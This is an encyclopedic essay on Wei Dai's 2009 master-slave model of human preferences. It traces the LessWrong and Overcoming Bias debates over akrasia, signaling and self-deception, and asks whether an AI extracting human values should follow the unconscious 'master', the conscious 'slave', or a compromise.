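# Wei Dai's Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences and the Question of Which Values an AI Should Learn

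## The two-part agent and the dispute that prompted it

The master-slave model of human preferences is a thought experiment about how to find out what a person wants. The computer engineer Wei Dai published it on 29 December 2009 as *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, a post on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and artificial intelligence. Dai imagined an agent whose mind consists of an unconscious "master" with a few fixed goals and a conscious "slave" that speaks, acts and holds whatever further values the master gives it. Dai meant the agent as a test case for AI proposals of the 2000s that relied on reading people's preferences, refining them and having a machine act on the result. Because the agent's two parts want different things, anyone who builds such a machine has to decide which part's preferences it should read.

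### Reading people's wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what was then the Singularity Institute, made the best known of these proposals in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly and asks for box A. A helper who knows the diamond is in box B but gives him box A has followed his words without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his "decision" and uses "volition" for what Fred would have chosen if he had known the facts.

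To serve a person's volition, the AI would take in knowledge of that person, possibly a complete readout of their brain state, combine it with whatever else it knew, and run a procedure that returned the volition. Yudkowsky admitted that this procedure was still "something complicated". For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster and better, were closer to the people they hope to be, and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

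In a mailing-list message of June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that humans "aren't expected utility maximizers", meaning that they don't choose by weighing outcomes on one consistent scale. The 2004 proposal uses the term "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. It also describes Fred, who has a deeply repressed desire to murder a man named Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky would not count killing Steve as helping Fred.

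So the proposal allows for conflict within a person. But there is still one Fred, and the AI is supposed to find out which of his desires he wants it to count. That is much harder with a mind in which two parties would give different answers.

### Means, ends and utility functions

Dai's question depends on the distinction Yudkowsky drew in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) between terminal values, which are things wanted for their own sake, and instrumental values, which are things wanted only because they help to get something else. For example, a man whose sister has pneumonia wants to give her penicillin because he wants to save her life. If he learned that penicillin would kill her, he would no longer want to give it to her, but he would still want to save her life.

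Yudkowsky makes this exact with a small decision system. A utility function gives each outcome a number: 1 if the sister lives, 0 if she dies. A second function gives the probability of each outcome for each action. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of utility times probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ U(*o*) · P(*o* | *a*)

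Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and withholding it scores 0.3, so the system gives it. Penicillin isn't in the utility function, so its value comes entirely from the system's beliefs about what it does and changes when those beliefs change.

Human minds do not label their values as terminal or instrumental. Yudkowsky points out that "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" feel like the same sort of conviction, though people usually hold the first because of the second. He adds that people cannot print out the network connecting their values. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Terminal Value* warns that nobody knows how far, if at all, the concept applies to living things.

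Preference extraction is any procedure that takes a person as input and returns a well-defined statement of what that person wants, such as a utility function. Extrapolation goes further and works out what the person would want with more knowledge and better thinking, as with Fred and the boxes. Extraction has to separate ends from means, because an AI that mistook penicillin for one of the man's ends would keep supplying it after the sister had recovered.

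### The quarrel over akrasia

Dai credited the model largely to the writings of Robin Hanson, an economist who had argued for years on the blog Overcoming Bias that people misdescribe their own motives. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, Hanson writes that people say they choose a profession to help others when prestige or income explains the choice better, and that they say they marry to help a partner when sex or security is the better explanation. He compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, which composes a high-minded story about what the company does and has some say over policy when image is at stake, though profit drives most of the decisions. In the month of Dai's post, Hanson made the same argument again, writing that people give "lip service and soft thought to high ideals" and mostly act for practical personal ends. Credit Writedowns' *Humans are built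 to be hypocritical* (2009) reproduces the passage.

Much of this is a theory of signaling, which is behaviour or belief that serves to impress or reassure other people. In the comments under his *Cynicism in Ev-Psych (and Econ?)* (2009), Yudkowsky quotes an earlier statement by Hanson that comes close to describing Dai's agent. According to Hanson, humans evolved to do what signals high status and, where possible, to consciously believe that they do it for nobler reasons.

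In August 2009 the argument turned to akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best, as in procrastination. The economist Bryan Caplan had suggested that much talk of weak will is a socially convenient story. His example is a man who drinks until he loses his wife and children. People pity him if he says he was a fool, but are appalled if he says he prefers whiskey to his family. He can keep drinking whichever he says, so he has a reason to express regret.

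Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, replied to this in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). Yvain calls Caplan's view the Cynic's Theory of akrasia and the ordinary view the Naive Theory. He first rejects the idea that the drinker is consciously lying, because people struggle with akrasia even when nobody can see them. Yvain had tried techniques against procrastination without telling anyone, and dieters who are alone generally either avoid cupcakes or feel guilty about eating them. This behaviour is still compatible with self-deception, since a dieter who had fooled himself would feel guilty in private too, and Yvain accepts that people who want to fool others begin by fooling themselves.

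Yvain argues that once the Cynic's Theory takes that form, it describes the same facts as the Naive Theory. On the Naive Theory, the drinker really wants to stop and an unconscious force hijacks his actions, while on the Cynic's Theory, he really wants to drink and his conscious mind hijacks his thoughts. In both, the conscious mind produces the signal and the unconscious mind produces the action, so the theories differ only on which preference to call "real". Yvain suggests that economists tend to favor the cynical version because they study purchases, which are actions.

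The choice of label still has consequences. Yvain's example is a wealthy woman who belongs to environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but keeps her gas-guzzling SUV and is usually too lazy to sort her recycling. A government trying to satisfy her preferences would reach different conclusions from her memberships and her driving. Yvain took the conscious side for moral reasons, but the equivalence itself gives no reason to choose either side.

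Dai applied the puzzle to AI a few months later, in a comment on LessWrong's December 2009 *Open Thread*. He asked whether, if Hanson is right that most of what people do is status-seeking, an AI that extracted our values would find mainly "status" and treat charity and curiosity as mere means to it. EStokes compared status to genetic fitness, which explains why people do things but isn't what they consciously strive for. Dai answered that a typical mind, taken as a whole, does seem to strive for status, and that people indifferent to status are much rarer than people indifferent to having more offspring. Another commenter, wedrifid, thought the AI would go one step further and end up with "getting laid".

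As the joke suggests, anyone who looks for a person's ends below what that person is aware of needs a reason to stop at one level and not the next. In the post that grew out of the comment, Dai settled this by stipulating an agent whose deepest goals are given.

### Inside the agent

The master stands for the unconscious parts of a human mind. Its four terminal values are health, sex, status and power. Dai supposes that a fairly simple utility function could represent them, and explains in the comments that they stay constant, though the master may change its strategy as circumstances change.

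The master has two ways of controlling the slave. The first is pleasure and pain. For example, the master can reward the slave for finding something tasty to eat. One reader said he had stopped playing computer games when his master "realized" that they brought no real-world status and cut off his enjoyment. Another reader suspected that the man had simply changed his own mind. The second is what Dai calls surgery on the slave's terminal values, in which the master adds or deletes one of the slave's ends.

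The master does not directly control the agent's actions, so it can get what it wants only through a slave that wants something else.

The slave corresponds to the conscious parts of the mind. It wants to gain pleasure, avoid pain, and pursue whatever other goals the master has given it. It is normally unaware of the master's actions. Pleasure and pain seem to follow certain events, and the slave learns to expect them. Its interests change from time to time for no reason it can see.

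Dai's main example is a number theorist. Suppose a talented agent can win status as a mathematician. The master cannot prove theorems itself, so it makes the slave obsessed with number theory. The slave works on the subject out of fascination and sees any admiration that follows as a by-product. Circumstances then change in some way Dai does not specify. Perhaps the agent's reputation is now so secure that another theorem would add little to it. The master replaces the slave's value for mathematics with others, and one day the number theorist has a sudden revelation that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that politics and philanthropy are the things to pursue. The slave experiences this as insight, while the master is still pursuing status and power.

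Dai was thinking of the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who did his great work on the foundations of mathematics early and later became a political campaigner. In a comment under the post, Dai also mentioned feeling more sympathy than before for people who give up their old interests for a cause.

The master needs surgery as well as rewards because a slave trained with pleasure alone would treat number theory as a means to pleasure and drop it for any easier source. A slave that wants theorems for their own sake keeps working through the dull years. Surgery also creates the problem for extraction, because number theory is one of the slave's terminal values, by the definition above, but also a tool that the master adopted for a purpose and later discarded.

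### Four features of human preference

Dai lists four familiar facts about people that the agent would reproduce.

People want pleasure, but most do not want to be wire-heads, with a device stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, and many find it hard to say why. A slave with only its two built-in values should welcome wire-heading, since nothing else could offer as much pleasure. But a wire-head has little chance of sex, status or power, which the master wants, so the master gives the slave a terminal value against wire-heading that is strong enough to outweigh all that pleasure. The slave feels the aversion but has no access to the reason for it.

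People also deny, apparently sincerely, that they pursue their interests for status. The agent can do the same without any special mechanism for lying, because the slave controls what the agent says and knows nothing about the master's goals. A mathematician who claims to love mathematics for its own sake is correctly reporting the slave's values.

The model can explain why people corrupted by power often seem to have meant well. While the agent is still gaining power, the master gives the slave altruistic values, so the slave seeks power in order to do good and can honestly say so. Once the agent has secured its position, the altruism no longer serves the master, so the master often removes it.

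That same month, Credit Writedowns described five experiments on power and hypocrisy. In some of them, researchers cast participants as a prime minister or a civil servant. The powerful group condemned over-reporting of travel expenses more strictly than the powerless group, but also reported larger winnings when they rolled dice in private for lottery tickets. These results support the general idea that power separates what people profess from what they do. They fit Dai's mechanism less well, because a slave that had lost a value should stop preaching it, and these participants preached it more strongly. The researchers had also assigned them their power, so they had not sought it for altruistic reasons.

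The last feature is the variety of human interests, such as abstract art, sports, model trains, and astronomy. Yudkowsky had already offered an evolutionary account of why human values are not simple, but Dai thought it did not explain why one person's interests differ so much from another's, or why they can change for no apparent reason. Both facts follow if a master chooses interests to suit its circumstances, since two people with the same four goals but different surroundings will end up with different hobbies. The explanation is loose because almost any interest brings status in some circle, which makes it hard to name a hobby that would count against the model. One of the first readers to reply thought mathematics was an implausible choice for a master that wants status and sex.

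### Whose preferences to extract

Dai called the agent a toy model that captures only some features of human preference. Dai singled out akrasia as something the agent "completely ignores", although a dispute over akrasia lay in the background. In Yvain's description, the unconscious mind determines what a person does, so a drinker can resolve to stop and still find himself drinking. Dai instead gave the slave control of action. The slave can be ignorant and can change its mind, but nothing in the agent can overrule it at the moment of acting. A conflict between the two parts therefore appears as a change of mind, never as weakness of will. Readers commenting on the post began to dispute whether the unconscious part of a real mind has goals of its own.

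The simplification suits the purpose. Dai wanted to put a definite agent in front of anyone with a procedure for extracting or extrapolating preferences, and to ask what the procedure would return and whether that answer would seem right. Before anyone can run the test, someone has to say whose preferences the procedure is looking for. Dai saw at least three possible answers:

- the preferences of master and slave together, as one individual, which suggests taking the master's goals as the true ends and the slave's values as means to them;
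- the preferences of the slave alone, the side that Yvain had taken in the argument over akrasia;
- a compromise between the two, or some aggregate of their preferences, with master and slave counting as separate individuals, which Dai took to be closest to Hanson's own position.

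## Does the unconscious mind have goals of its own?

Two of Dai's three answers assume that the master has preferences. The master in his toy agent has them because Dai gave it four goals. Many of the readers who replied in December 2009 doubted that anything in the human mind resembles this master.

### Agents inside an agent

The commenter pjeby accepted that people behave roughly as if Dai's model were true. He thought the list of four goals needed work, and that models which include time fit human behaviour better than utility functions do. His main objection was that neither the master nor the slave is an agent. Explaining a person by a smaller person inside, who wants things and gives orders, leaves the smaller person unexplained, and Dai's model has two such inner people. Pjeby thought the conscious part was more like a spokesperson than a decision-maker.

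Yudkowsky and another commenter, Tyrrell McAllister, answered that Dai had posed a moral question about a simplified agent. Yudkowsky imagined meeting aliens that really have such minds, being able to help them, and having to decide what "help" means. To decide this, he wanted more detail, such as whether the slave is literally conscious and the master is not.

Under this answer, Dai's agent can still serve as a test, since a procedure meant for any mind should give a sensible result for this one. But a procedure could fail this test and still give good answers about people, if no part of the human brain pursues status as the master does.

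One reader went further and argued that the physical description of the world contains no preferences, so attributing them to any system is a matter of interpretation. That objection applies equally to the master and the slave, so it gives no reason to favor either.

### Slaves with dead masters

Yudkowsky also commented on the model as a description of people. He found it easier to accept if he thought of a human as a slave with no master, and he described us as "slaves with dead masters". He agreed that pain and pleasure control us and that our moral beliefs drift towards pleasant thoughts, but he saw nothing with coherent goals behind this control. Evolution produced it in an ancestral environment, and outside that environment its operations make "surprisingly little sense".

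Michael Vassar, who then ran the Singularity Institute, read the model in a similar way, with evolution as the master and the brain as the slave. This reading makes Dai's question much easier. As another reader pointed out, natural selection does have a single coherent purpose, but most people on the forum already believed that it has no moral force, and calling it a master doesn't change that.

Dai replied that the master is part of the brain, and asked what else changes our interests so purposefully.

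Both views can account for a life like Bertrand Russell's. Evolution could have left behind a fixed rule, such as losing interest in work that has stopped bringing admiration, and a brain that followed the rule would look as if part of it were pursuing status. The two views predict different behavior when the rule no longer serves status. A master with goals of its own would change its strategy, while a brain with a fixed rule would keep following it. To support his view, Dai would need cases in which people's interests still shift to their advantage in surroundings unlike any their ancestors knew. Russell's change of career is suggestive, but a single biography can't show which explanation is right.

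### Torture and mathematics

Vassar also disputed the powers Dai gives the master, which uses pain as an instrument. He argued that if the brain contained such a master, the master could withhold pain whenever pain interfered with status or its other goals, so torture would not hurt.

A defender of the model could answer that pain under torture sometimes serves the master, because it makes the victim give in before suffering worse injuries, and health is one of the master's four goals. But prisoners who would gain more by holding out feel the pain too. The objection makes it hard to believe in a master that controls pain case by case, but it is weaker against one that works mainly by changing the slave's values.

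Vassar objected to Dai's main example, mathematics. He thought a master that wants status and sex would be unlikely to choose it, and proposed that mathematics and other human obsessions are misfires of a mechanism with a different purpose. Societies need people to pay sustained attention to unnatural tasks, such as digging dirt or hunting whales. Evolution could have met that need with a general mechanism that makes people obsessed with tasks their society encourages. In a society that encourages mathematics, some people will become obsessed with it, whether or not it does them any good.

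This objection is the most damaging one for preference extraction. In Dai's agent, a procedure could trace the number theorist's love of numbers back to status. If Vassar is right, nothing in the human mathematician adopted that interest as a means to anything, so a procedure that identified status as the real aim would attribute a purpose to the interest that it does not have.

### Changing beliefs as well as values

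Hanson thought many ways of dividing a mind in two are useful as long as nobody takes them too literally, but he objected that Dai had given the master too few ways to influence the slave. He wrote that a better story would have the master also interfere with the slave's beliefs and with stored combinations of beliefs and values.

The addition matters because expected utility depends on both beliefs and values. Suppose a slave wants to relieve poverty in its town. On the evidence, it has a 0.5 chance of succeeding by running a charity and a 0.3 chance by running for office. With a utility of 1 for success and 0 for failure, it runs the charity. A master that wants power could get the slave to run for office instead by giving it a strong terminal value for holding office, or by leaving its values alone and making it believe that running for office has a 0.8 chance of relieving poverty.

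Extrapolation would affect the two slaves differently. The slave with the false belief would go back to the charity once it learned the true chances, much as Fred would switch boxes on learning where the diamond is. The slave with the new terminal value would still want office, no matter how much it learned. So if the human unconscious works mostly by distorting beliefs, giving people better information would undo much of its influence.

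### Why a hypocrite needs some sincerity

Dai had left akrasia out of the model. Scott Alexander (2010), in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, added it by changing the model so that the unconscious controls action and the conscious mind controls speech. He took this arrangement from Phil Goetz, another LessWrong writer, and supported it with evidence from brain stimulation. When researchers activate a brain area that causes movement, the subject makes up a plausible reason for having moved. Alexander inferred that the unconscious acts and then leads the conscious mind to think the action was its own.

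Like Hanson, Alexander compared the conscious mind to a public relations agency. In his account, most people lie badly, so the unconscious walls off part of the mind, convinces that part that it has only admirable goals, and lets it do the talking.

If that were the whole arrangement, a person's words would have no connection with their actions. Alexander saw two problems with such a perfect hypocrite. First, other people would notice, and someone who never keeps promises cannot make lasting friends or allies, because people depend on promises wherever each side could gain by cheating the other. Second, the hypocrite's own conscious mind would notice. After swearing eternal love for the twentieth time and leaving the next morning, the person would begin to doubt their own word, and the doubt would show the next time they made the promise.

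So the unconscious has to put some resources into behaviour that matches the words. Alexander's example is a man in love with a woman who admires people who care about the rainforest. Whether he gives money to the World Wildlife Fund depends on how much he wants to win her, how impressed she would be, how much a donation would do to convince her, and what it costs. He must also give a little when a stranger asks and the woman isn't there, to keep his own conscious mind convinced. Alexander calls this self-signaling.

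On this view, akrasia occurs because the unconscious pursues the conscious mind's goals only as far as needed for other people, and the conscious mind itself, to believe in them. A person may sincerely think that saving a child's life, which Alexander priced at $900, matters more than a plasma television, and still keep buying televisions. Akrasia has limits for the same reason, since a person who never acted on a professed value would lose the benefit of professing it.

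Alexander had recently crossed a street to avoid a beggar. The amended model explains this behavior, which made no sense as a way of getting what he wanted, since he either wanted the beggar to have his money or he didn't. Once the beggar asks, the unconscious must either hand over money or let the conscious mind lose some of its belief in its own compassion. Crossing the street avoids both, but only while the conscious mind doesn't notice what is happening. After thinking it through, Alexander expected to do it less. He concluded that the unconscious benefits when the conscious mind reasons rather badly, because a conscious mind that worked out that saving the rainforest meant cycling to work would be harder to satisfy.

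Alexander did not think this explained every kind of akrasia. He attributed some of it to hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon. He also could not say when the conscious mind will openly criticise the unconscious, as people afraid of flying do when they call their fear stupid.

In the comments under *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, torekp accepted the division into conscious and unconscious but objected to crediting the unconscious with so much coherence and skill at pursuing goals. This objection is more serious for the amended model than for Dai's, because the unconscious must now estimate what each audience will believe and watch the conscious mind for signs of suspicion. Psychohistorian compared the theory to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to save a mistaken model of the planets, and thought evolution could have produced better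 liars more easily than it produced consciousness. Vassar doubted that the conscious part exists as a separate thing, but thought the unconscious contains some simple agents comparable to animals.

Alexander answered that he knew of no other model that explained mental conflict without skipping the difficult parts. He also admitted that he had wrongly assumed that almost everyone on the forum accepted the signaling theory of consciousness.

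The commenter cousin_it inferred from the model that people should suffer less akrasia when they have to finish a task to impress others than when just working on it is enough, but wasn't sure this was true in their own life. Alexander replied that he was partly inspired by Vassar's complaint that many people volunteered to help the Singularity Institute but few followed through once he gave them projects. That fits the prediction, since volunteering earns some credit before any work begins, but ordinary laziness could also explain it.

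### The cookie and the astronaut

In 2011 Alexander gave a reason for denying that the unconscious wants anything. He imagined a robot with a simple program that fires a laser at blue things. Observers conclude that the robot wants there to be less blue in the world, but are surprised when it ignores a projector producing a blue hologram. The robot follows a rule about when to fire, but the rule serves no aim. Alexander proposed distinguishing a preference from a mere urge by checking whether it keeps steering behaviour towards the same result when the situation changes.

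He applied the test to a dieter who feels tempted by a cookie. If someone takes the cookie away and offers the dieter a red button that would teleport one from the shop into his stomach, the dieter feels no urge to press it. If offered a green button that removes the craving, the dieter presses it without hesitation, even though he will then eat fewer cookies. If someone distracts the dieter until he forgets the cookie, he isn't annoyed afterwards at having missed it.

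Timmy, who wants to be an astronaut, would do the opposite in each case. He would press a button that made him an astronaut, and would avoid a button that removed his wish to be one, because then he would not become an astronaut. If someone distracted him until he missed the application deadline, he would be angry later.

Alexander concluded that the unconscious has tendencies rather than preferences, and compared bargaining with it to bargaining with a tornado. He rated the conscious mind only slightly higher, because it understands what a preference is but often fails to act on the ones it claims to have.

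Dai's master would pass the test because Dai stipulated that its goals are stable. When it turns the number theorist towards politics, it is still pursuing status, by a new route. The master cannot press buttons itself, but it would make the slave want to press one that brought status. It would also make the slave recoil from one that erased the master's own goals, just as it makes the slave recoil from wire-heading.

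The test can challenge the belief that people have such a master, but the cookie is a poor example for this purpose. A craving is one of the things a master would use to control a slave. Even if the craving has no aim of its own, something behind it might, just as an animal can have aims when a single reflex has none. A better test would be to change what brings a person status and see whether their cravings and interests change to match. If they don't, the human unconscious has no goals to include in a compromise.

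### An experiment on useful self-deception

Some of the proposed mechanisms can be tested experimentally. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others more effectively, which is close to the theory behind both Dai's model and Alexander's. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested Trivers's idea on 288 people in Munich. Participants spent ten minutes on a 15-item intelligence test and were then ranked in anonymous groups of four. The experimenters told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, in short face-to-face meetings, that they had done well. The other half were not told this.

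Everyone then privately stated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. Since exactly half the participants were in the top two, the average should have been 50%. It was 57.8% among those who knew nothing of the meetings and 62.0% among those who expected to persuade someone. This 4.2-point difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and dropping one unusually pessimistic participant made it non-significant. A second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, with averages of 54.4% and 60.8% respectively (p = 0.006).

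To test whether confidence helps people persuade others, the researchers gave the persuaders a hint about their results that was wrong a quarter of the time, so some became more confident than others by chance. At the meetings, each persuader said one sentence, giving their chance of being in the top two. For every percentage point the hint added to a persuader's private confidence, the listener's estimate rose by about a third of a point. Part of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the number the persuader had stated.

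*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) found the same overconfidence in a separate experiment, where some participants were paid for accurate beliefs and others for convincing a group. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random, and found that debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their side. In *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data on 473 debaters, and the gap of about 7 points between the two sides held up in all their checks. Nearly all of the shift came from people arguing for a motion, whose beliefs moved by about 9 points.

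These results support the part of the theory that Hanson wanted to add. The prospect of gain shifted people's private beliefs in the direction that helped them persuade others, even when accuracy was rewarded. The results also fit the claim that people can be sincere and self-serving at once.

It is less clear that any part of the mind is doing the deceiving. In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) planned to compare people paid to write persuasive messages with people paid only to summarise one side's arguments. If summarising shifts beliefs just as much, spending time with one-sided arguments is enough to explain the change. Rand and Zhang's 2025 paper on the question is titled *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. Time spent with one-sided arguments is a better explanation for the debaters, who had fifteen minutes to prepare a case,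 than for the Munich participants, who had only learned that a meeting was coming.

Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra (2025), in *Self-deception Beyond Speculation*, found few direct tests of Trivers's idea, some of them conflicting. In one, Wright and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire measure of self-deception were less credible when they lied. The review also describes the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that self-deception is ordinary biased judgement driven by motives, with no separate deceiver and deceived. The Munich results are compatible with Mele's view, under which the mind has no equivalent of the master in Dai's model.

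None of these experiments tested the master's other power, which is to change the slave's terminal values. The debating study came closest, because it also measured debaters' attitudes towards the motions. Brunetti and colleagues confirmed that arguing a side had no significant effect on these attitudes (p = 0.32), although it changed the debaters' factual beliefs. A single debate is a weak test of this power, since Dai's number theorist gives up mathematics only after a change in circumstances that could take years.

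## Whose values should count: the master's, the slave's or a compromise

Dai's agent has a master whether or not human minds do, so anyone who extracts its preferences has to choose between his three options. *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* gives a reason or a difficulty for each, and readers added more. Some of the disagreements depend on facts about the agent that Dai left open, but others are about which beings deserve moral consideration, which no further detail about the agent would settle.

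### The agent as one individual

Dai's argument for the master's goals starts from the fact that any mind contains many subroutines, smaller processes that each handle part of a larger task. Viewed in isolation, a subroutine seems to have its own subgoal as a terminal value. For example, the process that moves your eyes along a line of print seems to have no goal except reaching the end of the line, but nobody would list that among the things you want from life. Dai asked why the slave should be treated any differently. If it shouldn't, number theory is only a way for the agent to seek status.

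An AI that accepted this answer and set out to help the number theorist would provide health, sex, status and power. It would protect the agent's love of mathematics only while theorems were a good source of status, and it would have no reason to do so if it could make the agent famous more easily another way. The slave's suffering would matter only if it interfered with the master's four goals, so the AI would leave the agent's fear of disgrace in place if it kept the agent productive. The agent would sincerely protest that it had never wanted any of this. A defender of the master could reply that the slave's ignorance makes it useful as a spokesperson, so its protests are not evidence of what the agent wants.

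Serving many such agents at once is harder, because status is relative. Suppose 100 agents are ranked from 1 to 100, and *f*(*r*) is the value to a master of having rank *r*. If all the masters value rank in the same way, the total is always

*f*(1) + *f*(2) + … + *f*(100)

regardless of who has which rank. An AI that gave the agents equal weight could reorder them but could never increase this total. Power over other agents has a similar limit. Health does not, so the AI would work mostly on health and do little about the goals that made the number theorist take up mathematics and then politics. Yudkowsky's proposal to act where people's wishes agree would run into the same trouble, since each master wants its own agent on top.

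The AI could partly get around this by creating more circles, so that more agents could be at the top of one. Whether that would satisfy the masters depends on whether they care about their standing in a small circle or in society as a whole, which Dai did not specify. Either way, the problem is practical. If two people want the same seat, the fact that only one can have it doesn't show that either is mistaken about wanting it.

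A commenter under *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* objected to treating a person as a single agent. The commenter said Caplan had argued that obsessive-compulsive disorder isn't really a disease, because someone who washes their hands compulsively would stop if threatened with a gun, and so must like washing. By that reasoning, a person with a broken foot merely prefers not to climb stairs. The commenter concluded that whatever people mean by "myself", it isn't the combined output of their brain. This is a strong objection to inferring a person's desires from behaviour alone. It is weaker against Dai's first option, because Dai stipulated the master's goals rather than inferring them from behaviour.

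### The argument from consciousness

Dai's first reason for treating the slave differently from other subroutines was that the slave is supposed to be conscious and the master isn't, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. He credited the argument to Scott Alexander, who had given it in two sentences at the end of *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?*. Alexander wrote that conscious minds can be rational, are informed by morality and have qualia (felt experiences), and that unconscious minds lack all three. Hanson complained in the comments that Alexander had treated this as too obvious to need an argument, so Alexander gave his reasons in full.

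Alexander uses "I" for whatever has his experiences, which he takes to be his conscious mind. He has no selfish reason to care about his unconscious, because he doesn't feel its states except when they affect his conscious ones. He has no moral reason either, because he thinks only aware beings deserve moral consideration, and he considers his unconscious no more aware than a rock.

Alexander also thinks his unconscious reasons badly. It makes him afraid of haunted mansions when he is sure there are no ghosts, and it stops him from asking a woman out when the worst she could do is refuse. He suspects it is following old rules about avoiding danger and loss of status where they no longer help. Its morality seems no better to him, because it values a photogenic American above a starving Ethiopian, and one identifiable person above fifty who are only a statistic. He admits that his obsessive-compulsive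 disorder might bias him. His unconscious sometimes demands that he close a door 82 times, and all of its other urges seem to him more like that demand than like anything worth respecting.

Hanson replied that the only evidence that the conscious mind was superior was its own opinion, which could easily be self-serving. The conscious mind has biases too, so examples of unconscious error prove little without a comparison between the two. He added that other parts of the brain could have experiences without the part that talks being aware of them.

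Alexander answered that the first objection could be made against any belief, since someone could also dismiss his acceptance of evolution as just his opinion. He thought that anyone who claimed there was a second person in his head, with hidden experiences, had the burden of proof. He expected his unconscious to have no view on the matter. But he treated the existence of a second person as a factual question, and said that if he had multiple personalities he would owe the others respect and cooperation.

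Much of this argument fails when applied to Dai's agent. The master doesn't reason badly, since it keeps the same four goals and changes its strategy when circumstances change. The slave's goals are unstable, and it mistakes the master's changes to them for insight. Its moral values don't independently favor it either, because the master installed them and may remove them. The only remaining reason to prefer the slave is that it has conscious experience. That reason is decisive for someone who believes that only conscious beings matter, provided that the master is unconscious.

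Alexander also used a version of the subroutine argument against the unconscious. He called it a set of single-purpose programs and said he owed his lust no more than he would owe a laptop programmed to detect beautiful women and display an instruction to mate with them. In Dai's argument, the conscious part is the subroutine because it serves the master's purposes, while Alexander considers the unconscious parts subroutines because they are narrow and feel nothing. The two could therefore agree completely about how a mind works and still disagree about which part is merely a subroutine.

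### The slave designs the AI

Dai's second reason for favouring the slave was that it runs the agent's daily life and might be able to overthrow the master. While it still had altruistic values, the slave could write an AI with those values and start it before the master had time to delete the slave's values.

Dai's account of how power corrupts implies that the slave might not have long to do this. An agent close to launching a powerful AI is close to securing power, so the slave would have to act before the master noticed that altruism was no longer useful.

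Vassar thought the slave's position made Dai's question easier. We are the slave, he wrote, and we are designing the AI, so whatever we choose to do will be an extraction of our preferences. Those preferences might include some concern for the master. We might also help the master against our wishes for a reason like the "meta-golden rule", which Vassar associated with the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. This rule tells us to treat weaker beings as we would want stronger ones to treat us.

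Wedrifid took a similar position but was more precise about how much the master's preferences should count. If he were the slave, or working on its behalf, he would count them only as much as the slave cared about them. He expected most slaves to feel some empathy for their masters, so the result would be a compromise at the slave's discretion. He saw no need to find an objectively correct way to extract preferences, since the people doing the extracting can choose whichever preferences they want.

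But Vassar and wedrifid leave the slave's own decision open. A slave that wants to do right by the master still has to work out what that requires, and knowing that the choice is its own doesn't help. Their answer also works best when people build an AI for themselves. A programmer extracting preferences from a stranger has to decide which part of the stranger to consult. Wedrifid considered this too, imagining that he wanted to help an alien species with such minds. He said he might pick whichever part had the preferences he found most appealing, and he was comfortable overriding the other. Someone who wants to help the aliens on their own terms could not accept that.

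### Values that depend on the date

Dai objects to using the slave's preferences because they are neither stable nor consistent. The values an AI extracted would depend on when and in what circumstances it extracted them, and Dai thought that this randomness "seems wrong". For example, an AI would promote mathematics if it extracted the number theorist's values before the master altered them, but politics and philanthropy if it did so afterwards.

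Vassar asked what was wrong with randomness. People often come to want something partly by chance and keep wanting it for its own sake, even after thinking about how the desire arose. His example was romantic love. Someone who met their partner because a train was cancelled does not love them any less when they remember how they met.

This answers a worry about where values come from, but Dai was also worried about how long they last. A couple can separate, whereas a powerful AI might keep enforcing the values it was given. The master also changes the slave's values when doing so serves status and power, not at random. A closer comparison would be a man who discovers that his parents arranged the cancelled train and plan to end the marriage when a richer match appears. He might still love his wife, but he would have more to consider than if they had met by chance.

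Vassar also suggested that agents could remove the randomness by trading across "Everett branches", the parallel histories in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Versions of the agent with different values could each agree to give some weight to the others' values. If they all reasoned the same way, each would build much the same AI, and the date of extraction would matter less. The slave would then be promoting mathematics partly for the sake of versions of itself that it could never meet, which many people would find harder to accept than the randomness.

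The commenter whpearson raised the case of a child, whose values would be frozen if they were extracted before the child had grown up. One answer is to extrapolate what the child would want with more knowledge and further development. For Dai's agent, though, someone has to decide which changes count as development. The number theorist's revelation about mathematics feels like learning but is the master's surgery on the slave's values. A procedure that could inspect the agent might distinguish learning from surgery, but it would still need a moral rule about whether to undo the surgery. Undoing all of it would leave a slave that wanted only pleasure and the absence of pain.

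### Peace between the parts

Hanson wanted the conflicting parts of a person to compromise. In August 2009, he told Alexander that he had never argued that the unconscious was right and the conscious mind wrong. He said that at a recent meetup he had argued for peace between the parts, but everyone he spoke to favoured "vigilant internal war".

Hanson argues in *Prefer Peace* (2009) that no side within a person is strong enough to win a clean victory, so all-out war risks destroying everything, and each side can expect to get more of what it wants from a deal. In *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs*, he considers people who say they want to lose weight but don't eat less, and asks which way of thinking is their true one. He suggests that perhaps neither is, and that people contain a contradiction they don't want to admit. His call for compromise also fits his wider outlook, which Caplan describes in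 *The Deal Delusion* as "dealism". A dealist stops asking who is right and helps people reach agreements that benefit all of them.

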